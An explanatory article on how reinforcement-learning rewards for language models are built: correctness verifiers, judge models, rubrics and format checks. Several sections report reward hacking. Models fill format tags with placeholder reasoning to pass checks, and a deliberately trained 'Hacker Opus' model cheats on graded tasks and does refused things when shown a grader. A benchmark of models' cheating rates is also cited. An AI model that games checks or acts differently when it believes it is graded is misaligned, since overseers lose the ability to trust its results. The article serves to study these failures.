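# Reward components in reinforcement learning for language models: correctness, format, language, citations, tool use and length

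## How a reward score changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program makes an attempt, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the training software adjusts the program so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to imitate examples of good answers. This later stage requires only questions and a way to score the replies, so nobody has to write ideal answers for it.

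The reward is a number that developers usually assemble from several separately computed parts, called reward components. One component might score whether the answer is correct, and another whether it keeps to a required layout. Components often change a model in ways their designers did not plan, and most of the reasons are visible in a single training step.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. "Policy" here means the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

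A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model answers each prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ. A rollout is one complete answer, including any calls to tools such as a search engine and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. Group sizes vary. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its later reasoning models, describes steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step. The first of those models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went through 10,400 such steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

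Each rollout receives a reward, but the update does not use that number directly. It uses the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Rollouts with rewards above the group's mean have a positive advantage. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, describes how training makes these rollouts more likely. Rollouts with rewards below the mean become less likely.

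At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal parameters would alter the probability of the tokens in a rollout. It then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger adjustments for larger advantages. GRPO also caps the change. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in one round of updates before the cap takes effect under the usual setting. Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. This penalty is off by default in Hugging Face's open training library, according to its manual, *GRPO Trainer*.

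PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO saves that computation by comparing each finished answer's reward with the group average for the same question. DeepSeek-R1 gives another reason to avoid this prediction when chains of thought are long. The model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the start of an answer predicts its score poorly.

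*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, regardless of what each token contributed to the outcome. Suppose a model makes an error halfway through a proof, notices it, repeats itself for two pages and then gives the right answer. GRPO reinforces the error, the repetition and the correction equally. Over many rollouts, the useless parts should tend to average out because they also appear in wrong answers. But the model comes to produce more of anything that happens to correlate with high scores.

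### A worked group

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an illustration. The answer is 77. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two of them give 77. A program scores those two 1 and the other six 0.

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.43. Each right rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of each of the two right answers more strongly than it pushes down the probability of each of the six wrong ones.

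The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of advantages, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

A lone success on a hard question gets a bigger push than any single success on an easy one, but the total push is largest when half the answers in the group are right. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a general version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside any penalty for drift, the largest update a group can cause is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is greatest at an even split between right and wrong answers.

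The absolute size of the reward does not affect the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common multiple. For example, DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while DeepSeek-R1 gives 1 and 0, and the resulting advantages are identical. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. According to Hugging Face's manual, it may bias training depending on how difficult a question is. Hugging Face's library lets users turn the division off, in which case the raw size of the reward matters again. Developers have also proposed other versions of the formula for rewards with several components.

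### Groups with equal scores

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for reward design. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to 0 in that case, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

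*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training only on 190 problems from a standard mathematics set that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the remaining update came mainly from the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Groups with no spread in reward become more common as the model improves, because it solves more of the questions every time. DAPO samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. When its developers added this filter, as the last of five changes, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. The extra sampling takes computing time, but they found that training still reached the same performance sooner. Hugging Face's library records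 the share of rollouts in groups with no spread, so developers can track how much of the training signal is being lost.

On hard tasks, a right-or-wrong reward cannot reinforce a correct behaviour that never appears in a group of outputs, because every output in the group gets the same score. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps with no visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Clay and colleagues also tried a graded reward, which gave more credit to outputs that needed fewer edits to match the quotation. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never showed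 before.

A spread of rewards does not guarantee useful training, because the quality of the training depends on where the differences in reward come from. The same group trained models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. These rewards differed from each other, so the formula still turned them into advantages. On a broad mix of prompts, this made the models' outputs more random and their abilities worse. On a narrow set of mathematics questions, it could help if the model was already likely to answer correctly, because its most common answers also received most of the random rewards.

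### Rules, tests and judge models

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts rewards into those that follow fixed rules, those that come from a trained model, and those a model derives from its own feedback. Nearly all the rewards in the published recipes discussed here are of the first two kinds.

A verifier is a program that checks an output against a reference answer, a test suite or a rule. In the prime-number example, the model puts its final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, and the verifier extracts the boxed answer and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier runs the program. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier checks three known values, including that the tenth is 55. Developers can give a reward of 1 only if every test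 passes, or give partial credit in proportion to the number passed. Partial credit makes scores vary more within a group, but it also rewards code that does not work.

A short program can't judge the quality of many outputs, such as a summary of a contract. For these, developers use a judge model, which is a language model that scores the outputs of the model being trained, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) samples eight rollouts per prompt and has GPT-5.4 Mini judge each one on every criterion. The reward is the share of the rubric's points that the answer earned, minus penalties for specified mistakes.

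People can read and understand a judge model's verdict on each criterion, but *Autorubric* (2026) notes that no program can confirm it the way one confirms a sum. Judging can be inexpensive, and Autorubric's judge cost about $12 for a run of 50 training steps on a few hundred prompts. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) also limits cost by sending every rollout to a cheap judge and only the uncertain cases to a stronger one.

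At first, developers trained a reward model on people's choices between answers and used its score as the reward. According to Lambert, rule-based rewards became central after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed that they could improve reasoning.

### Why one component is rarely enough

When an answer is right, the update reinforces its whole text. If the reward scores only correctness, most other properties of that text can drift.

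Some of those properties matter to the scoring itself. A verifier that looks for the answer inside a box will miss one written in the middle of a sentence and give a correct rollout 0. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward therefore included a format component, which rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. Other properties matter to the reader. With only accuracy and format in its reward, the same model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a language component for its successor, R1. A research report can reach a true conclusion and cite nothing that supports it, which is one reason *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines a judge's rubric score with rewards for citation quality, tool use and format. Length matters because each token costs money. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, to thousands of tokens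 on some problems, and DeepSeek reports that the finished R1 still reasons excessively over simple questions.

When a reward has several components, the developer multiplies each by a number, called its weight, before adding them together. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave accuracy and format equal weight, and DeepRubric gives the rubric score the largest weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.2. A correct, well-formatted rollout scores 1.2, a correct but badly formatted one scores 1, and an incorrect but well-formatted one scores 0.2.

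The weights set a clear order of priorities within a group that has both right and wrong answers, but not when every answer is wrong. If all eight rollouts for a very hard question are wrong and four of them are well formatted, the rewards are 0.2 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight on format, so the model learns formatting from such questions as strongly as it would learn correctness if four of the rollouts had been right.

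In more extreme cases, this becomes reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the race, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

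A language model's reward can rise while its performance falls, so a developer who watches only the reward may not notice the decline. When DeepSeek trained against a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy declined.

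Verma's remedy for a hacked reward with several components is a gate, a rule that counts one component only if a condition holds, usually that the answer is correct. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a gate when training a model to write rubrics. A rubric scores 1 if it leads to the same preference between two answers that people expressed, and −1 otherwise. The shortest of the successful rubrics scores 1.1, so a rubric gets no bonus for brevity unless it works. Even then, the bonus applies only when the successful rubrics average at least five items, which keeps the model from cutting them down to almost nothing.

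Gates also have a drawback. In the example above, a gate on the format component would give all eight wrong rollouts a score of 0, whatever their format. The model could no longer earn reward for well-formatted wrong answers, but the scores in the group would be equal again, so the question would not help a model that has yet to learn to put its answer where the verifier checks for it.

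## Correctness rewards and the programs that check answers

A mathematics verifier can fail when it extracts the final answer from a rollout, rewrites it in a standard form or compares it with a reference answer.

Developers can choose among several rules for finding the answer in a rollout. The loosest accepts the rollout if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so it can reward a model that computed the right number on the way to a wrong conclusion. Another takes the last number in the text and would extract 3 instead of 12 from an ending such as "so she needs 12 eggs for the 3 cakes". The strictest reads only the text inside a designated tag or box. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on a standard mathematics test by up to 10 points.

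Normalising an answer means rewriting it in a standard form to remove differences that don't matter, such as stray spaces or the comma in 18,000. The program can then compare answers by exact text match, by numerical match within some tolerance, or by a symbolic check, in which algebra software tests whether two expressions are equal. An exact match treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, while a numerical match treats them as the same. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives equivalent pairs that more careful rules can still miss, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Somebody has to write a rule for each such case, and even careful rule sets miss some.

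### Right answers that score zero

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a verifier's false-negative rate as the share of right answers it rejects, and its false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Most errors by rule-based mathematics checkers are false negatives, meaning that the checker rejects a correct answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. But on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions and 35% to 58% of those to general science questions. Another study rechecked 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct.

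Many wrong rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was provably a mistake. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software library gave different results on about half of them. For one default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. These rates are for generated rewrites, not the answers a model would typically write, so the error rate in a real training run could be much lower. Still, two developers who both report using "a mathematics verifier" may be training on noticeably different rewards.

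The reference answer can also be wrong, and improving how the model's answer is compared with it won't fix that. Gupta and Joshi mention a sample of database-query questions in which 62% had annotation errors.

### Tests as rewards for code

For code, the choice between paying only for a program that passes every test and paying in proportion to the share passed can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a group of eight programs faces ten tests:

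| Programs | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | +1.73 | +1.04 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.27 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, training makes the three nearly working programs less likely, by as much as the three useless ones. Under the proportional rule, training makes the nearly working programs more likely, although they don't work. The proportional rule helps a model that cannot yet write a fully correct program and would otherwise score 0 every time. It is less useful later, when the model could be learning to pass all ten tests instead of eight.

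Partial-credit scores can also differ too little to matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that read images, and some of their checks score a transcription by how many edits it would need to match the reference. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9, so the difference nearly disappears when the developer adds this score to others. Their system therefore spreads out the scores within each group. If every rollout in a group scores below a pass mark, the system spreads the scores only between 0 and 0.5, so that the best of a bad group cannot earn full credit.

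Code tests tend to err in the opposite direction from mathematics rules, because a wrong program can pass if no test exposes its error. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how many wrong answers different checkers catch. Public code tests caught 82% to 91%, checks on the constraints of logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%. The paper calls such checkers one-sided because an answer that fails is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. It recommends trusting rejections and treating accepted answers as unproven. That advice would be poor for the rule-based mathematics checkers above, because it is their rejections that are unreliable.

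In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained a small coding model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps. In one condition the reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and in the other from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The conditions were otherwise identical, and Zhang repeated each with five random seeds.

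The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, scored with the larger test set, the model trained on the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better than the one trained on the weak tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. Training on the weak tests therefore often rewarded broken code, but it didn't make the model measurably worse.

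This is probably because the model never learned to exploit the gaps. It already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and their share of the rewards did not grow, even when Zhang extended the training. Results were similar for two other small models. Larger models, longer training or harder tasks could give different results, and Zhang makes no claim about them.

Zhang could also predict where the false positives would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated strongly (0.80) with the number of wrong rewards the model later received on each task. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the problem.

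### What each error teaches

Suppose all eight rollouts for an easy question are right, but one writes its answer in a notation that the verifier cannot read. Seven score 1 and one scores 0, which gives the rejected rollout an advantage of −2.65, the largest magnitude possible in a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. A false negative therefore has the strongest effect on questions the model already answers reliably, and it teaches the model notation. On a very hard question, if the verifier rejects the only right answer in the group, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that answer.

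False negatives reduce final performance somewhat. In one comparison from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker averaged 51.8, while one trained with the wrongly rejected answers restored averaged 54.5.

A false positive trains the model to give a wrong answer more often, and even a low false positive rate can matter a great deal on hard questions. If a model answers 2% of problems correctly and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, then out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are right and 49 are wrong but accepted. About 70% of the rewards therefore go to wrong answers.

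If errors strike at random, the model can still learn. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the average difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is 1 minus the checker's false positive and false negative rates, so it is 1 when checking is perfect. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, and training should still move in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 the checker rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

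Experiments broadly agree with the formula. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which puts J at 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But J does not fully predict the results. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped only 30%, and in other work false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

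Verifier errors that follow a pattern can be far worse. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, built arithmetic tasks with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer with a particular surface feature. The model learned to produce the feature and reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted the feature only half the time, the model did not learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Zhang's result is consistent with this, since each false positive came from one wrong program on one task, which left no general trick to learn.

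A developer can't rely on the training run to reveal such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. It shows mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing right ones. The paper's correction needs separate audits, in which a person or a system other than the verifier establishes whether a sample of answers is right.

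### Rules first, then a judge

Since rules reject too many right answers, a natural fix is to have a judge model check the answers that rules can't verify. *SearchArt* (2026), a Huawei Cloud system for training models to answer questions through long web searches, calls this design rule-first, judge-fallback. Its rules test for an exact match, numerical agreement, equality of two sets, or another condition suited to the task. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1. If the rules can't determine whether the answer is correct, for instance because the model used another name for the same person or answered in another language, the result is "inconclusive" rather than 0. A judge model then receives the question, the model's answer and the reference, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

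In SearchArt's formula, the rules can accept an answer but never reject one, and a judge model checks any answer they don't accept. This makes sense because the answers that rules accept are nearly always right, and it saves money because the judge checks fewer answers. But the judge then has to check all the plainly wrong answers, and judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than rules do. In one comparison on the same mathematics test, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a judge model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. One exception, cited by Gupta and Joshi, is a learned reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

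Adding a judge to rule-based checks has produced modest measured gains. One combination added 2.3 points to performance and 25.7% to training time. Another used a small model only when the rules rejected an answer, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and 6% to the time per step. The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. In one study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

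SearchArt also audits its judge. An automated auditor looks for unreliable verdicts using a written list of known failures, which grows after each experiment. SearchArt accepts a new version of the list only if it catches at least 95% of a set of known cheating cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean ones. This guards against known failures, but new ones have to appear in an experiment before they can be added to the list.

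### Scoring without a reference answer

A worried parent's question about a fever has no reference answer to compare with, so developers have a judge score the reply against a rubric. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each s is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight, and the software clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

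Adding up the points for each criterion lets easy criteria make up for a hard one. A rubric for answers to a message about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten pieces of useful advice. An answer that includes all the advice but omits the ambulance would score 10/15, or 0.67, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" would score 5/15, or 0.33.

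*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in practice. Training on such rubrics raised a small model's score on detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that doctors wrote and training did not use, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person. The trained model wrote much longer answers, but cutting them by 42% did not restore the score. Grouping the training criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method, which adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. A judge model applied the doctors' criteria, so doctors might have scored the answers differently.

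Yu and colleagues use a judge only for criteria that a program cannot check. For a criterion such as "gives the time as 14:30", a language model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model is not given the target, so it cannot copy it. The judge scores criteria that require interpretation, giving no credit, half credit or full credit. Some criteria are essential, and an answer that fails any of them scores 0 overall. Across three sets of training data, this method beat a plain correctness reward by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 tests.

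A judge that seems adequate at first may become less reliable as training changes the answers it scores. In one medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge wrongly credited 39% of the criteria that the model newly appeared to meet early in training, and 65% later on. A strong judge showed no such trend. But a better judge cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Even with the strong judge, other judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts.

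### An accurate rule that trained badly

A small open experiment suggests that training with the most accurate of several verifiers doesn't always work best. It compared the three extraction rules described earlier, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with hand-made labels on 48 of 50 answers. The experimenter attributed both disagreements to mistakes in the hand labels.

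On 500 answers from the model, the last-number rule agreed best with the judge, with an F1 of 0.938. F1 combines the share of a rule's acceptances that are right with the share of right answers it accepts. The rule that accepts the reference answer anywhere scored 0.813, because about 30% of its acceptances were wrong. The rule that checks only inside a tag scored 0.473, because it missed about two-thirds of the right answers.

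The experimenter then trained a separate model with each rule as the correctness reward. According to the judge, the untrained model answered 0.460 of the test questions correctly, compared with 0.460 after training with the anywhere rule, 0.480 with the tag rule and 0.320 with the last-number rule. The first two rules barely changed the score, while the last-number rule lowered it, even though it was the most accurate of the three at checking answers. The model trained with that rule still reasoned step by step, and most of its new mistakes were small arithmetic errors.

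These results are weak evidence for a ranking. Each rule had a single training run on 100 problems, and the test had 50 questions, so the scores correspond to 16, 23 and 24 right answers. If the scores were independent samples, the gaps between the lowest score and the other two would be only about one and a half times their standard error. The judged scores came from models that always chose the most likely next token. The order changed when the models chose tokens with some randomness, as they do in training, and the last-number rule scored the answers. The anywhere rule then came first with 0.343, followed by the last-number rule with 0.325 and the tag rule with 0.282.

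Accuracy measured under the tag rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270 during training, but the share of answers with the tag in place also rose over the same period, from 0.417 to 0.890. Much of the measured gain therefore probably came from better tagging rather than better mathematics.

Other work gives some support to the point that a verifier's accuracy in checking answers is a poor guide to its value as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

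### Models trained on faulty tasks

Verifier errors could also affect how a model behaves outside the tasks where they occur. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this by deliberately training a version of Claude on the most faulty graded tasks they could find, where cheating scores higher than honest work. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily and began cheating on other graded tasks too.

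The habit did not spread to everything. On safety tests that had nothing to do with grading, benchmarks or hacking, the model behaved no worse than the regular version, and it refused to help with violence or to escape human control. But when the researchers told it that they would grade its response and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. The appearance of being graded seems to trigger the habit, whatever the subject of the task. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so for an agent whose everyday work includes automated checks. The result comes from one deliberately extreme training run and may not hold for other models.

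The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0% in November 2026. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

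Gray Swan attributes much of this behaviour to training that rewarded models for passing a check. But the benchmark tests only the finished model, so it cannot show which verifier or reward caused a high cheating rate. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would be more likely than not to cheat at least once.

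## Format rewards

A format check is a short program that tests the layout of a rollout, regardless of whether its answer is right. Most published checks look for reasoning between a pair of tags, a final answer in a second pair of tags or a box, or valid JSON, a standard text format for passing data to other software.

Many correctness rewards also implicitly reward format, because their verifiers check only the text inside a box or tag and reject correct answers written elsewhere. This includes some rewards used in experiments that supposedly had no format reward.

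The strictest format checks cover the whole output. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, uses a single pattern that requires an opening tag for the reasoning mode, a reasoning block, an answer block and a matching closing tag. Any text outside these parts reduces the score from 1 to 0.

For JSON, *RL-Struct* (2025) gives one reward for output that software can parse and another for including all the required fields. The model learned valid syntax within about 100 steps and improved the content afterwards. Removing the parsing reward sharply increased syntax errors, and removing the other led the model to leave out required fields.

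### Passing the check without reasoning

Suppose the question is "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" and the check counts tags. It requires one opening and one closing tag for the reasoning, and the same for the answer. These five invented outputs all give the right answer, £8:

| Output | Each tag appears once | Tags also in order | Reasoning block also non-empty, with no text outside the blocks |
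|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block works out that 12 pens are four lots of three, then answer block | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty reasoning block, then answer block | pass | pass | fail |
| Working in plain text, then a reasoning block containing only "8", then answer block | pass | pass | fail |
| Answer block, then reasoning block | pass | fail | fail |
| Reasoning block containing only "thinking process here", then answer block | pass | pass | pass |

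Each extra rule catches another way of gaming the reward, but the last output passes all of them because they check the layout, not whether the text is a placeholder or an argument.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Under their early format rules, the model skipped the reasoning block, reasoned inside the answer block, guessed repeatedly, or went back to reasoning after it had answered. Sometimes it repeated the question or wrote phrases like "thinking process here".

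Xie and colleagues patched the format rules each time the model exploited them, and describe the final version as nearly unhackable. It requires each tag exactly once and in order, an answer the verifier can extract, and genuine reasoning, although pattern matching alone cannot establish that the reasoning is genuine. The model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 0.19 to 0.89, but that gain comes from the whole training recipe, so it does not measure the contribution of the format rules.

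Another candidate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to break the rules by writing blocks of Python code. Xie and colleagues penalised this but could not fully stop it, and they built on a general-purpose model instead.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Developers differ on what a right answer in the wrong format should earn. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a strict scale that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for any answer that breaks the format. Under this scale, a right answer that isn't in a box scores lower than a boxed wrong answer.

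Lenient designs still favor right answers when the format is faulty. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a penalty between 0 and 1 for faults such as repeated reasoning tags, so a right answer still earns a positive reward. *SO-Bench* (2025), which covers structured output from models that read images, multiplies the score by 0.8 if the output is valid JSON but does not fit the required structure.

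The difference matters most for a model that has not yet learned the format. Suppose a group of eight contains three right answers without a box, one wrong answer in a box, and four wrong answers without a box. The lenient scale here gives 1 for right and −1 for wrong, and subtracts 0.5 for a missing box:

| Rollouts | Strict reward | Strict advantage | Lenient reward | Lenient advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
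| 3 right, no box | −1 | −0.38 | 0.5 | +1.27 |
| 1 wrong, boxed | 0 | +2.65 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 wrong, no box | −1 | −0.38 | −1.5 | −0.87 |

The strict scale reinforces only the wrong answer and makes the right answers less likely. The lenient scale does the opposite, but it works only if the verifier can find an answer outside the box.

Zeng and colleagues found that the strict scale harmed both models they describe. Llama-3.1-8B struggled to follow the format. Its outputs quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and then its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much shorter. With a reward for correctness alone, Llama's average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0, and Qwen's rose from 40.3 to 55.2. These results are evidence against a heavy penalty, but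 a small bonus for good format might not do the same damage.

A comparison in *Search-P1*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), supports that distinction. They trained models at Tencent to answer questions by searching, with a strict format rule, a softer one, or none. The strict rule gave no reward to badly formatted output, so rewards were close to zero early in training, when format errors were common. Accuracy rose fastest with the softer rule. Verma lists the format reward among the first things to check when a run's reward stays at zero, along with the answer extractor and the spread of scores within groups.

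### Training on format alone

The small open experiment that compared three extraction rules also trained its Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on three other rewards. One gave 1 for an answer inside the requested tag, whatever the answer was. Another rewarded only correctness, and accepted the reference answer anywhere in the text. The last combined the two, with weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format. Each run lasted 100 steps:

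| Reward | Format compliance, start → end | Accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correctness only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Training on format alone removed most of the model's ability to solve the problems. By step 20, format compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. One plausible reason is that the model got no reward for working through a problem. Doing so could even lose it the format reward, because an output that reached the 512-token limit before the answer tag scored 0.

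Training on correctness alone had the opposite effect, though a milder one, and the model nearly stopped using the tag. The combined reward kept almost all of the accuracy gain and also improved the format. These are again single runs, but the collapse in accuracy is too large to dismiss easily.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got nearly the opposite result at the Chinese company Baichuan. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems without using the reference answers. Their format reward gave 1 if the answer followed the conventions of a written solution and algebra software could parse it. The second version added a length reward, which rose to a maximum at half the permitted length and then fell, and which a badly formatted answer could not benefit from. Scores are percentages, and the average is over all three tests:

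| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Correctness | 26.7 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
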